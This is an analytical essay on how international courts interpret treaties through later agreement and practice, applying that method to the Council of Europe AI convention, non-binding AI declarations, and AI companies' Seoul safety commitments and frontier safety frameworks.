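The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits its parties to holding warming "well below" 2°C and to "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. Read alone, those words make 2°C the firmer limit. The parties' later conference decisions, at Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023, put more emphasis on 1.5°C. In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on states' obligations on climate change, the ICJ treated these decisions as subsequent agreements under Article 31(3)(a) and concluded that 1.5°C had become the parties' agreed primary temperature goal.

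That was a significant shift to read into decisions that did not announce a new interpretation. The Glasgow decision also reaffirmed the wording on 2°C, so the Court had to infer which figure took priority. Its reading has support because both figures were already in the treaty and the parties had adopted the later decisions by consensus. Even with the goal settled, Verfassungsblog notes, the Court left open how the pledges each country sets for itself under the Paris Agreement affect its separate duty of care under customary law.

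*Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the case about Japan's research whaling, reached the opposite result on this point. Australia, supported by New Zealand, relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, the body in which the parties to the whaling treaty meet. Some of these urged members to allow killing whales for research only if non-lethal methods would not work. The ICJ found that many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they were neither a subsequent agreement nor practice that established one.

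The resolutions still had some effect. Japan accepted that it had to give due regard to the Whaling Commission's recommendations, and the judges found little sign that it had studied whether non-lethal methods were feasible, which counted against Japan in their ruling on its programme. A party can stop a resolution from fixing the treaty's meaning by voting against it, but it may still have to explain why it did not follow the resolution.

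The Council of Europe's AI convention tasks its conference of the parties with making recommendations on interpretation and application. A recommendation that every party supported could become evidence of the treaty's meaning, as the Glasgow decision did. One adopted despite a party's objection would be closer to the whaling resolutions. It would help if each recommendation stated which phrase it interprets and whether any party disagreed, so that a later court doesn't have to guess.

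### When an interpretation changes the treaty

The parties to a treaty can amend it whenever all of them agree, but amendments usually need ratification, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. Ministers can avoid both by describing a change as an interpretation. But requiring ratification for every clarification would leave most treaties stuck with problems their drafters did not foresee.

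In 1966 the International Law Commission proposed an article that would have let the parties modify a treaty through their practice. Governments removed it at the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, and the 2018 conclusions note that the possibility has not gained general recognition. Still, it seems that an interpretation can move some way from a treaty's wording if everybody accepts it for long enough. Under the UN Charter, for example, most Security Council decisions need "the concurring votes of the permanent members", and an abstention isn't obviously a concurring vote. But from its early years the Council has treated a resolution as adopted when a permanent member abstains. South Africa challenged this in the Namibia proceedings, and the ICJ rejected the challenge in 1971 because UN members had generally accepted the practice.

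Canada, Mexico and the United States tested the boundary more abruptly under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Chapter 11 let foreign investors bring claims against the three governments before arbitration tribunals. Article 1105 entitled investors to "treatment in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001 the tribunal in *Pope & Talbot v Canada*, a case about quotas on timber exports, decided that fair and equitable treatment was a requirement beyond the minimum standard that customary law sets for the treatment of foreigners. That reading would have made it easier for investors to win.

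On 31 July 2001 the three countries' trade ministers, meeting as the Free Trade Commission, issued a note of interpretation. It limited Article 1105 to the customary minimum standard and provided that a breach of another part of the treaty would not in itself breach Article 1105. The note was stronger than an ordinary subsequent agreement in one respect, because NAFTA made the Commission's interpretations binding on the tribunals.

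Investors attacked the note as an amendment. Article 1105 referred to "international law" in general, and the note had narrowed this to customary law without any of the three countries ratifying a change. Investors also objected that all three governments were defending claims when they issued the note, so they had in effect reinterpreted the rule in the middle of their own cases. In 2002 the *Pope & Talbot* tribunal wrote that, if it had to choose, it would call the note an amendment. It decided that it didn't have to choose, because Canada had breached even the note's lower standard.

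Later tribunals mostly accepted the note. In *ADF v United States* (2003), the arbitrators reasoned that nobody could explain the parties' meaning with more authority than all the parties themselves. This is persuasive about who may interpret a treaty, but it doesn't answer the objection about timing. The later trade agreement between Canada and the EU addresses timing more directly by letting its joint committee choose the date from which its binding interpretations take effect, so the committee can leave pending cases alone.

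### The dispute over the right to strike

In the NAFTA dispute, all the parties agreed and only investors objected. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which employers and workers vote alongside governments, the states themselves disagreed. Most shared a reading of Convention No. 87, a few did not, and expert bodies had supported the majority for decades. The convention, adopted in 1948, protects the freedom of workers and employers to form and run organisations, but it does not mention strikes.

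The history in the ICJ's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) begins in 1952, when one ILO committee called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights without attributing it to this convention. In 1959 the Committee of Experts, which reviews how states apply ILO treaties, suggested "a possibility" that a ban on strikes might run counter to Convention No. 87. By 1983 it considered a general ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association, and in 1992 it found that the right of workers' organisations to organise their activities "includes recourse to strikes". Five commissions of inquiry, which the ILO sets up to examine serious complaints, reached the same view between 1971 and 2023.

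Employers' representatives have challenged both this reading and the Committee of Experts' authority to interpret the convention since 1989. The second objection threatened the ILO more, because a committee that can't interpret a treaty will struggle to judge whether a state has broken it.

The dispute stopped part of the ILO's work in 2012. Each year a separate committee of governments, employers and workers picks a list of cases from the experts' report and questions the states concerned. That year the employers refused to discuss cases involving a right to strike. The two sides could not agree on a list, so the committee examined no cases of non-compliance. It resumed work later but has since left the right to strike out of its conclusions on individual cases.

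In 2013 the employers argued that the ILO's constitution reserved interpretation to the ICJ. They asked for the experts' reports to include a statement that the experts' views were not binding. Governments tried to mediate. In February 2015 the government members of the ILO's Governing Body, its executive board, jointly stated that freedom of association could not be fully realised without protecting a right to strike. This was a strong sign of what governments thought, although the 28 governments in the group were only a fraction of the states bound by the convention.

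Further negotiations failed. According to the ILO's *The Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2023), a note its secretariat prepared for the ICJ, the leader of the workers' group formally asked in July 2023 for an urgent referral to the Court. The first draft contained two questions: whether the convention protects the right to strike, and whether the Committee of Experts was competent to find that it does and to specify the limits of that right. The Governing Body voted on a version without the second question.

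The Governing Body approved the referral on 10 November 2023 by 33 votes to 21, with two abstentions, according to *O direito de greve*, an analysis by the Brazilian think tank CEBRI. The body has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. If all the employers voted against and all the workers voted in favour, as seems likely, the governments voted 19 to seven in favour.

In *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue to Define the Scope*, the International Organisation of Employers reaffirmed that it acknowledged workers' right to strike, but it wanted the ILO's annual conference to set the limits of that right in a new standard. That position is hard to reconcile with the employers' argument ten years earlier that interpretation belonged to the Court, although one can deny a committee's authority without wanting to litigate. The statement also described the referral as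 a vote on whether the experts' guidance was the only legitimate guidance, but the Governing Body had referred a different question.

### How the Court reached its answer

In its opinion of 21 May 2026, the ICJ began with the ordinary meaning of the text. Article 3 of the convention gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", and Article 10 describes their purpose as "furthering and defending" workers' interests. A strike serves this purpose, so the judges thought "activities" could include strikes. The convention allows national law to restrict the rights of the police and armed forces, and requires everybody to respect the law of the land, but nothing in it excludes strikes. The Court also thought freedom of association would be less effective without strikes. It concluded from the text and purpose of the convention that it protects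 the right to strike.

The Court then looked for later agreement. No one identified a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3)(a). As for practice, the Court found that a significant majority of the parties had accepted the expert bodies' reading, but that a number of parties had challenged it over the years. Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland opposed it in the proceedings. These conflicting positions ruled out an agreement under Article 31(3)(b), however large the majority. The expert bodies' statements are not the practice of states, so they would have mattered under that provision only if they had led the states to agree or had recorded an agreement.

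The participants had also cited national laws and court decisions on strikes, but the Court drew no conclusion from them about the parties' agreement. A state may well protect strikes for reasons unrelated to Convention No. 87. The river treaty illustrates the same problem.

The Court found more support in Article 31(3)(c), on other rules of international law. Two human rights covenants of 1966 refer to Convention No. 87. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights expressly protects the right to strike, within the limits of national law. The covenant on civil and political rights protects freedom of association, and for more than 25 years its monitoring committee has read this to include strikes.

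Eight parties to Convention No. 87 are outside the economic covenant and seven are outside the civil one. The Court held that this did not matter if the covenants expressed a "common understanding" among the Convention's parties, and that near-universal membership could indicate one. It therefore checked the four parties that belong to neither covenant. The Comoros, Cuba and Kiribati had each made statements to ILO bodies suggesting that they recognised the right to strike, or at least did not forbid it. Saint Lucia had said nothing since it joined in 1980, and the Court took the lack of objection as a sign that it agreed.

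The judges then checked their answer against the drafting history, as Article 32 allows. This history was the employers' best evidence. Before the 1948 conference, the ILO's secretariat had written that several governments had emphasised, "justifiably it would appear", that the proposed convention did not concern the right to strike. But the secretariat's questionnaire had asked only about strikes by public officials, and most governments had addressed only that in their answers. The Court called the history inconclusive.

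The majority's practice could not establish an agreement of all the parties, but it could confirm a meaning that the Court had already found. Regional treaties in Africa, Europe, the Americas and the Arab world supported the same meaning. The Court repeated that it had no duty to follow the views of the ILO's expert and supervisory bodies, but it gave them "great weight", a phrase it had used in 2010 about the UN Human Rights Committee.

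It decided by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud voted against.

### Where the judges disagreed

Julia Emtseva describes several of the disagreements in *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Judge Tomka thought the drafting history left little doubt that the negotiators never meant to include a right to strike, and he accused the majority of cherry-picking. He also objected that the expert bodies had not seriously interpreted the treaty and that states had persistently contested the bodies' view. In his opinion, by giving the experts "great weight", the Court validated their authority and so answered the question that the Governing Body had removed.

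Some judges in the majority had doubts about the weight too. Judge Bhandari preferred "due weight", which would vary with each body's expertise and the degree of consensus behind its view. He thought the stronger phrase suited human rights committees, which work more like courts. Judge Tladi thought it premature to assign expert bodies' views to Article 32, since the Court had often used such views without classifying them. Vice-President Sebutinde found the text so clear that Article 32 was unnecessary.

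The step involving the covenants is the most vulnerable. Julius Nippert and Simon Geiersbach explain in *(Un)Common Understandings* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that Judge Tomka would take other rules into account only if they bind every party to the treaty. Judge Hmoud warned against binding states indirectly to something they had not accepted. Judge Abraham found the reasoning circular, because the Court relied on committees' readings of the covenants before establishing how much weight those readings carried. Judge Nolte, who had led the work on the 2018 conclusions, agreed with the majority's general approach but questioned whether silence alone could show a common understanding. He would have used the covenants under Article 32.

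Nippert and Geiersbach defend the treatment of Saint Lucia up to a point, because the state was fully able to speak for itself and had decades to object. But they criticise the Court for not explaining when silence amounts to consent. Under the 2018 conclusions, nobody may presume from a state's silence that it accepts an expert body's interpretation. The conclusions' definition of expert bodies excludes organs of an international organisation, so this rule does not strictly cover the ILO's committee. The reason for the rule still seems to apply, since small governments can't answer every report a committee publishes.

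The Court's use of Article 31(3)(b) is also in some tension with its use of Article 31(3)(c). Under the former, it found no agreement in practice because a few states were openly opposed, yet under the latter it found a common understanding in the covenants despite the same opposition. It pointed out that Costa Rica and Switzerland had made no reservation to the covenant's article on strikes, and that Japan and Bangladesh had not rejected the right outright. But a state can accept a right to strike under one treaty and deny that another treaty contains it, as Switzerland evidently did.

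The result doesn't depend on this step, because the Court had already reached the same answer from the text. In *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, Pradhan (2026) agrees that leaving out the right to strike would defeat the convention's main purpose, but thinks the Court needed reasoning more consistent with state consent. The textual argument and the majority's practice are safer models for interpreting other treaties than the inference from Saint Lucia.

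### What the opinion left open

The Court did not decide the content or scope of the right to strike, or the conditions for using it, so it did not settle whether a government may require notice of a strike, impose a cooling-off period or ban strikes in hospitals. The question before the Court also did not cover the authority of the Committee of Experts. Emtseva points out that this authority, rather than the existence of the right, had been the employers' main concern, so they still have a basis for their objections.

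Nigeria's main employers' association has already taken the Court's silence on limits as support for leaving the regulation of strikes to national law, according to a Völkerrechtsblog article on the opinion's early consequences. *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87*, from the American labour law blog OnLabor, is more optimistic and regards the challenge to the supervisory system as resolved. The employers' response seems a better guide to what will follow, because a government can now accept that the convention protects strikes and still defend nearly every restriction it has, until somebody decides which restrictions go too far. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) likewise calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion.

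The ILO could narrow the remaining differences by writing a new convention on strikes, as the employers proposed, or by letting its expert bodies continue case by case. The Governing Body was due to consider the opinion and any follow-up in November 2026, according to TWN, the Third World Network's news service. It met that month and re-elected the ILO's director-general, Gilbert Houngbo (Observador, *Houngbo reeleito para segundo mandato na OIT após retirada de Yolanda Díaz*, 2026), but no decision on the right to strike appears to have become public by early December.

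## Applying the treaty rules to AI declarations and pledges

The rules that the ICJ used on the right to strike apply directly to only one of the main AI texts, the Council of Europe's convention, which is not yet in force. They apply to declarations between governments only by analogy, and the International Law Commission has barely begun to consider how far that analogy holds. The analogy is weaker still for company pledges, because a company makes its pledge to people who have promised nothing in return.

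### The AI convention

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If enough states ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

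Until the treaty enters into force, it has no parties in the strict sense. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, a later agreement on a treaty's meaning can count if it is reached after the text is final, which for this treaty was May 2024. But a state can hardly show how it applies a treaty that doesn't yet bind it, so for now the signatories' statements are better evidence of the treaty's meaning than their conduct.

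Once the convention is in force, its Conference of the Parties can recommend interpretations, examine problems in applying the convention, and examine the effects of parties' declarations. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months. Those rules will presumably determine whether it can adopt a recommendation over a party's objection.

Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in public bodies and private companies. The Conference chooses the format. It could ask each party how it interprets a vague duty, such as the one to have "adequate" transparency requirements, which would produce official answers that others can compare. If it asks only for a list of laws, a later interpreter won't know whether those laws had anything to do with the treaty, the same problem the ICJ had with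 national strike laws.

The dispute clause is weak because no court or tribunal has automatic authority over parties that disagree about the convention. They must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the Conference. The European Court of Human Rights does not supervise this convention, but could use it when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights. The court held in *Demir and Baykara v Turkey* (2008) that it may consider other treaties for this purpose, including treaties that the state in question hasn't ratified.

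Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reports that commentators thought the convention lacked enforcement mechanisms and created loopholes. Both criticisms seem fair. The convention excludes national defence, lets states exempt national security work, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet available for use. The research exclusion would keep many disputes about unreleased frontier models away from the Conference. Still, regular meetings let states object to each other's readings, so silence is somewhat better evidence of acceptance than it would be for a declaration with no follow-up.

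### The choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private activity, each party must address the risks, but can choose whether to apply the convention's main chapters to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Overheid.nl reproduces the three declarations made so far, which differ in how they would apply to, for example, a bank that uses AI to refuse loans.

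| Signatory | Declaration | Consequence for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, September 2024 | Applies the main chapters to companies | Norway must provide for remedies, including enough information for an applicant to contest a refusal |
| Ukraine, May 2025 | Will take other appropriate measures, none of them named | Unclear until Ukraine chooses the measures |
| EU, May 2026 | Applies the main chapters through its AI Act, with other EU law possibly contributing | The bank follows the AI Act and any other relevant EU law |

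None of these is a reservation, because the convention itself requires the choice. It allows no reservations except one for federal states.

The EU's declaration needs the closest reading. It resembles Norway's, but it refers to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, and it relies mainly on one law, the AI Act. If the EU later repeals part of the Act, it could argue that its duty under the convention has shrunk accordingly, since it had declared that it would perform the duty through the Act. Another party could answer that the EU chose the full set of obligations and is no longer meeting them. The second argument is stronger, because a party can't use its own law as an excuse for not performing a treaty.

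Parties may amend their declarations at any time, so Norway could switch to Ukraine's option. Eighteen signatories have made no declaration and can wait until they ratify to make one. They include Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are headquartered.

### Non-binding agreements between governments

The International Law Commission took up non-binding agreements in 2023 and appointed Mathias Forteau as Special Rapporteur to research the subject and propose texts. His *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) records that many governments were wary and wanted existing practice clarified without losing the flexibility that makes such agreements useful. Malaysia opposed even lists of standard terms, because they might limit what states could write.

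The Commission's Drafting Committee adopted five draft conclusions in May 2026. Its chair, Rolf Einar Fife, explained them to the full Commission on 5 June.

| Draft conclusion | Content | Consequence for an AI declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and purpose | Offers "elements of clarification" | Governments get guidance, with no new rules to obey |
| 2. Rules or procedures | Does not affect how states and organisations draft and adopt such agreements | A ministry still follows its own government's procedure |
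| 3. Use of terms | Covers written agreements between states, international organisations or both that "as such" have no binding effect under international law | Agreements between ministries or cities can qualify, but company pledges can't |
| 4. Assessment | Whether an agreement binds depends on the participants' intention, case by case | The title doesn't settle the question |
| 5. Express indication | A statement in the agreement that it is not binding is "normally sufficient" | One sentence can prevent most arguments about status |

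The definition may leave out some AI texts that governments have signed. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, notes that the project covers only documents containing commitments, not every political agreement. The Paris Call contains some commitments by governments to one another, but the Bletchley Declaration contains hardly any, so it is a borderline case.

Two ICJ judgments show that a document's title matters little in deciding whether it is a treaty. In 2017 the Court held that a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya was a treaty. In 2025 it held that a document between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea was not one, although Gabon called it the Bata Convention.

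The Committee wrote "normally" in the fifth conclusion because the rest of an agreement may contradict its disclaimer, for instance by setting up a procedure for legal disputes. Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, describes two codes of conduct on piracy that are expressly non-binding except for one provision, on mutual assistance in one code and on consultations in the other. Governments could similarly make only the duty to consult binding in an AI declaration, so that a government asked about its interpretation would have to discuss it. Forteau wrote in his third report that even one binding provision turns an agreement into a treaty, but he has since promised to address these exceptions. A government that wanted to avoid ratification would need to check whether a binding duty to consult would make the declaration a treaty before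 including one.

Draft conclusions 4 and 5 help determine whether an agreement is binding, but none of the five draft conclusions explains how to interpret an agreement. Some members wanted draft conclusion 2 to mention interpretation, but the Committee limited it to drafting and adoption.

### Legal effects without legal force

The words "as such" in the definition allow for indirect effects. According to Fife, some members pointed out that an agreement need not be binding to count as subsequent practice under a treaty. The Paris Call could therefore one day help to interpret the Council of Europe's convention, if the Call's signatories showed that they were applying the convention. But the governments that signed the Call only partly overlap with the parties to the convention, so the Call could not establish an agreement of all the parties and would be supplementary evidence at most.

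In his third report, of February 2026, Forteau made preliminary observations on these effects, and Santalova expects him to propose conclusions on them in 2027. She says the members were fairly comfortable with using non-binding agreements as aids to interpreting treaties, as evidence of customary law, or as a step towards a treaty. They were more cautious about good faith and about estoppel, a rule that can stop a state from going back on a position that another state has relied on.

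The report also raised the possibility of applying treaty rules on interpretation, amendment and termination to non-binding agreements by analogy. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports*, Oyarzábal (2026) opposed exploring this because it risked blurring the line between treaties and non-binding agreements. He told the Commission that he had once recommended non-binding agreements as if they had no indirect effects, but had come to accept that they could have some.

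His objection is a good reason not to borrow the legal consequences of the treaty rules, but a weaker reason not to borrow their method. When governments disagree about what "timely" means in the Paris Call, it is sensible to ask what they agreed later, how each has behaved, and who objected, and nobody needs a rule of international law to do that. The Vienna Convention, however, obliges an interpreter to take a later agreement into account, and no such obligation exists for the Call. A government that endorsed a shared reading one year and ignored it the next would break no law, though others could fairly hold the inconsistency against it.

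Oyarzábal also doubted that later practice could turn a non-binding agreement into a treaty. He thought states might instead take on a separate obligation that matched it. He worried that in countries where the legislature must approve treaties, ministers could avoid that approval by signing a non-binding agreement and letting practice make it binding. A cautious government would have a reason not to follow an AI declaration consistently if doing so could create a legal duty.

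### How the OECD changed a definition

The OECD has shown how later agreement can work without a treaty. Its 2019 principles defined an AI system partly by its "human-defined objectives", a phrase that fitted poorly with systems that learn their aims from data. On 8 November 2023 the OECD Council, which includes all member countries, replaced the phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". It also added "content" to the list of outputs, which made it clearer that the definition covered systems that generate text and images.

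The updated definition also needed explaining, so in March 2024 the OECD published an *Explanatory Memorandum on the Updated OECD Definition of an AI System*, which goes through it phrase by phrase, with examples. A rule that a car must stop at a red light has an implicit objective, because nobody has written down the aim of obeying the law or avoiding a crash. A language model can also have an implicit objective, since it learns from its training data to produce plausible replies.

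The Council amended the definition, and the memorandum interpreted it. Under a treaty, the amendment might have needed ratification in dozens of countries, and governments would have been tempted to present it as an interpretation, as investors accused the NAFTA countries of doing. Because the OECD principles are not binding, the Council could openly change the text in a day. Non-members that adhere to the principles, such as Argentina and Brazil, had no seat on the Council.

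The Council of Europe's convention then copied the new wording almost word for word, and the EU's AI Act stays close to it. Interpretations still differ. The memorandum describes a broad category, from simple systems to complex ones, whereas European Commission guidelines of February 2025 exclude some basic data processing and simple prediction from the Act's definition. The two are compatible, because the memorandum says users may need to narrow the definition for a particular purpose. But a company that knew only the OECD text could misjudge whether the Act covers its product. If the OECD changed its definition again, the convention's would stay the same until its parties amended it or agreed on a new interpretation.

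The OECD also had an easier task than most AI negotiators will. A government gives up little by agreeing to a definition until somebody attaches a duty to it. A memorandum on what "timely" means would mean that particular companies had been reporting too late, and they would have strong reason to resist it.

### The legal standing of a company pledge

Company pledges fall outside the Commission's project. The Drafting Committee based the list of state bodies in the third conclusion on older texts that also mentioned "other entities", but it left those words out because readers might think they covered private entities. The definition also excludes an agreement between an international organisation and a company, such as the cooperation agreement with Microsoft that the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The Paris Call is harder to classify because governments and companies signed it together.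 The governments' promises to each other could fall within the definition, but the companies' promises do not.

An AI developer's conduct does not count as subsequent practice under the 2018 conclusions, just as the chemical company's conduct did not in the river example.

A closer model in international law is the unilateral declaration, a promise a state makes on its own. Australia and New Zealand took France to the ICJ over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 1974 the Court held that France had bound itself to stop, because its president and ministers had publicly announced that the tests would end. The promise was binding even though nobody had accepted it or given anything in return. The Court looked at the words, the circumstances and whether France had intended to be bound.

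A company pledge has much the same structure, but the rule is for states, and one part of it suits companies poorly. The Court called for a restrictive interpretation when a state limits its own freedom of action. That approach would favor companies, but it is based on respect for the independence of states, which companies can't claim. Contract law in many countries instead resolves doubtful wording against whoever wrote it. That seems fairer for a frontier safety framework, which the company drafts alone. It is less obviously fair for the White House commitments or the Seoul text, because governments helped shape the wording.

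### What can replace practice

Without treaty practice to draw on, someone interpreting a pledge can start with the company's own statements. Companies tend to describe a promise more broadly when they announce it than when someone invokes it. It is reasonable to hold a company to its announcement, because that version reached the public and earned the company credit.

The government that invited the pledge may have published its own account of what it means. Officials who negotiated the text know what they asked for and what the companies refused, but they also like to announce strong promises, so they may overstate in a press release what the companies agreed to. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, which could be long after the administration that negotiated them has left office. A later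 administration has no special knowledge of what the words meant, and it may prefer a looser reading because it dislikes regulation.

Other signatories' reactions are usually poor evidence of what a pledge means. Siam's silence about the map counted against it because a state would normally protest at losing a temple. An AI company has little reason to protest when a rival tests its models lightly, and may welcome the precedent. A company that objects could be trying to win customers. Its objection is more convincing if the company already meets the stricter standard.

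Under laws on misleading statements, the meaning of a pledge also depends on how its audience reads it. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it matters to their choices, whatever the company privately meant. The agency has long used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises, including Facebook.

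Such laws can cover statements about a company's conduct as well as its products. In *Kasky v Nike* (2002), California's highest court allowed an activist to sue Nike for false advertising over its public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. The parties settled the following year, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

EU consumer law comes closest to addressing pledges. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader can mislead consumers by failing to keep commitments in a code of conduct it has agreed to follow. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the trader must have indicated in its marketing or sales that the code binds it. The failure must also be likely to affect a consumer's decision, such as whether to buy. The Seoul promise to publish a framework is firm, and anyone can check whether it was kept. The promise to consult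 governments "as appropriate" would almost certainly not count as firm and verifiable. A company that made both promises but never mentioned them to customers might avoid the rule.

Investors have similar difficulty suing over vague promises. In *Singh v Cigna* (2019), a US appeals court rejected a claim based partly on a health insurer's code of ethics, because its statements about integrity were too generic for investors to rely on. In *Macquarie v Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the main rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. A company that publishes nothing about its testing is therefore safer under that rule than one that publishes only favourable results.

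These laws give companies a reason to keep their pledges vague. Because they protect buyers and investors, they would also do little for someone who was harmed by a badly tested model but had never bought anything from its developer.

### Who can relax a pledge

The parties' practice matters in interpreting a treaty because each party has both made and received promises. If all of them accept a looser reading, each gives up something it was owed, and nobody else has a legal claim to the stricter reading. Companies that sign a pledge are all on the side that owes something, so their shared practice alone cannot loosen it. Similarly, if every tenant in a building starts paying rent a week late, the leases do not change unless the landlord accepts it.

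It is less clear who the other party is when a company makes a pledge to a government and the public. The British parliamentarians who complained in 2025 that Google had broken its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro were not the government that had co-hosted the summit, and they had not negotiated the text. But Google's promises included public transparency, so the government was not the only one entitled to complain.

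The Uniform Commercial Code, part of American commercial law, has a workable rule for a similar problem. The way one side performs a contract can help show what the contract means if the other side knew about it, had a chance to object and went along with it. Trade customs can also help, but express terms prevail over both. Under this approach, common industry practice could clarify a technical word like "red-teaming", which specialists understand best, but it could not turn a promise to publish test results at release into a promise to publish them months later.

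Courts have also refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the forecast and lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The case weakens the argument that testing is "appropriate" because every competitor does the same, although it was about negligence and doesn't settle what a promise means.

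Companies can fairly reply that governments often know about their practice and don't object. An official who receives a developer's confidential test results two weeks late, year after year, and never complains has probably accepted the delay. It seems best to ask whom each clause was meant to benefit. A government can waive the deadline for reports that only it receives, but not for a model card that the company promised to the public, most of whom will not have known that the card was late.

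## Judging a disputed company pledge

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, so anyone who wants to judge it has to compare each clause with what Google did. The clause's wording, its purpose, the company's conduct before the dispute, and other signatories' conduct can all serve as evidence. Other signatories' conduct is usually the weakest evidence because they are bound by the same commitments.

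### What the companies promised at Seoul

AGORA's copy of the Seoul text opens with a list of good practices, which the companies affirm, followed by eight numbered paragraphs. The parts most likely to cause an argument leave much for each company to decide.

| Subject | What the company promised | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (II) | To set out when a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose the threshold, and monitor how close its models are | Where the threshold lies, and whether it measures capability, risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model |
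| Halting (IV) | To go further with a model only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold, and otherwise not to develop or deploy it at all | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| Testing (I, opening list) | To assess a model's risks before deploying it, consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and have both staff and outsiders attack its frontier models | Which outsiders test, when, and with how much access |
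| Public reporting (VII, opening list) | To report models' capabilities and limits, and be open about how it carries out the other promises | When to publish, and whether the exceptions for risk and commercial secrets apply |
| Outsiders' role (VIII) | To explain how outsiders help to assess risks, if they do | How much detail to give |

The text limits this freedom with the condition that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who must be able to assess this. A threshold would fail this condition if it were so vague that even the company couldn't tell when a model had crossed it.

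Each company also decides which of its models count as frontier models. In April 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The wording of the commitments supports OpenAI, because they cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. The purpose of the commitments supports OpenAI less, because it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose risks it had thought worth reporting.

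### Which signatories published a framework

The signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tracks who met that deadline. The December edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers 12 published frameworks. By then, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had joined the original 16 signatories, bringing the total to 20. Ten of the frameworks came from original signatories and the other two from Magic and Nvidia.

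Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when METR made its first comparison in August 2024. Most of the others published theirs around the time of the Paris summit. xAI released only a draft at that time and finished it in August 2025.

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories without a framework in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some may have published one since. Four of the six had signed at Seoul, and a charge of breach against those four is easy to prove because they had promised a particular document by a particular date. The text required a framework from every signatory, including any that might argue it had no frontier model to write about.

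The cases of IBM and Samsung are less clear. The promised framework had to focus on severe risks. IBM instead summarised its existing governance practices, which counts against it. Samsung did publish a safety framework, but it covers AI that runs on devices such as phones, and models that small seem unlikely to pose catastrophic dangers.

A framework doesn't prove good practice either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), which grades companies on safety, ranked Mistral last, but xAI also received a failing grade even though it had a framework.

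### How the frameworks differ

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's has none.

Amazon and xAI set conditions for withholding a model from release but none for stopping its development. The Seoul paragraph on halting covers both release and development, so their frameworks seem to omit part of what the companies promised to set out. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia are the three companies whose frameworks have no capability thresholds. That omission is easier to defend, because the Seoul text lets companies use other kinds of threshold.

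The frameworks that do have thresholds word them differently. The table compares the biological weapons thresholds in six of them. Most of these thresholds also cover chemical or nuclear weapons.

| Framework | Threshold | When the company stops |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | Withdraws the model if it can't reduce the risk adequately; pauses training of comparable models until their security is good enough |
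| OpenAI | Gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Leadership decides on release and may accept remaining risk; development halts at a higher "critical" level until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Helps people with low to medium resources to cause additional severe harm, compared with having no generative AI | May proceed if it judges that safeguards have brought the risk to an "appropriate level" |
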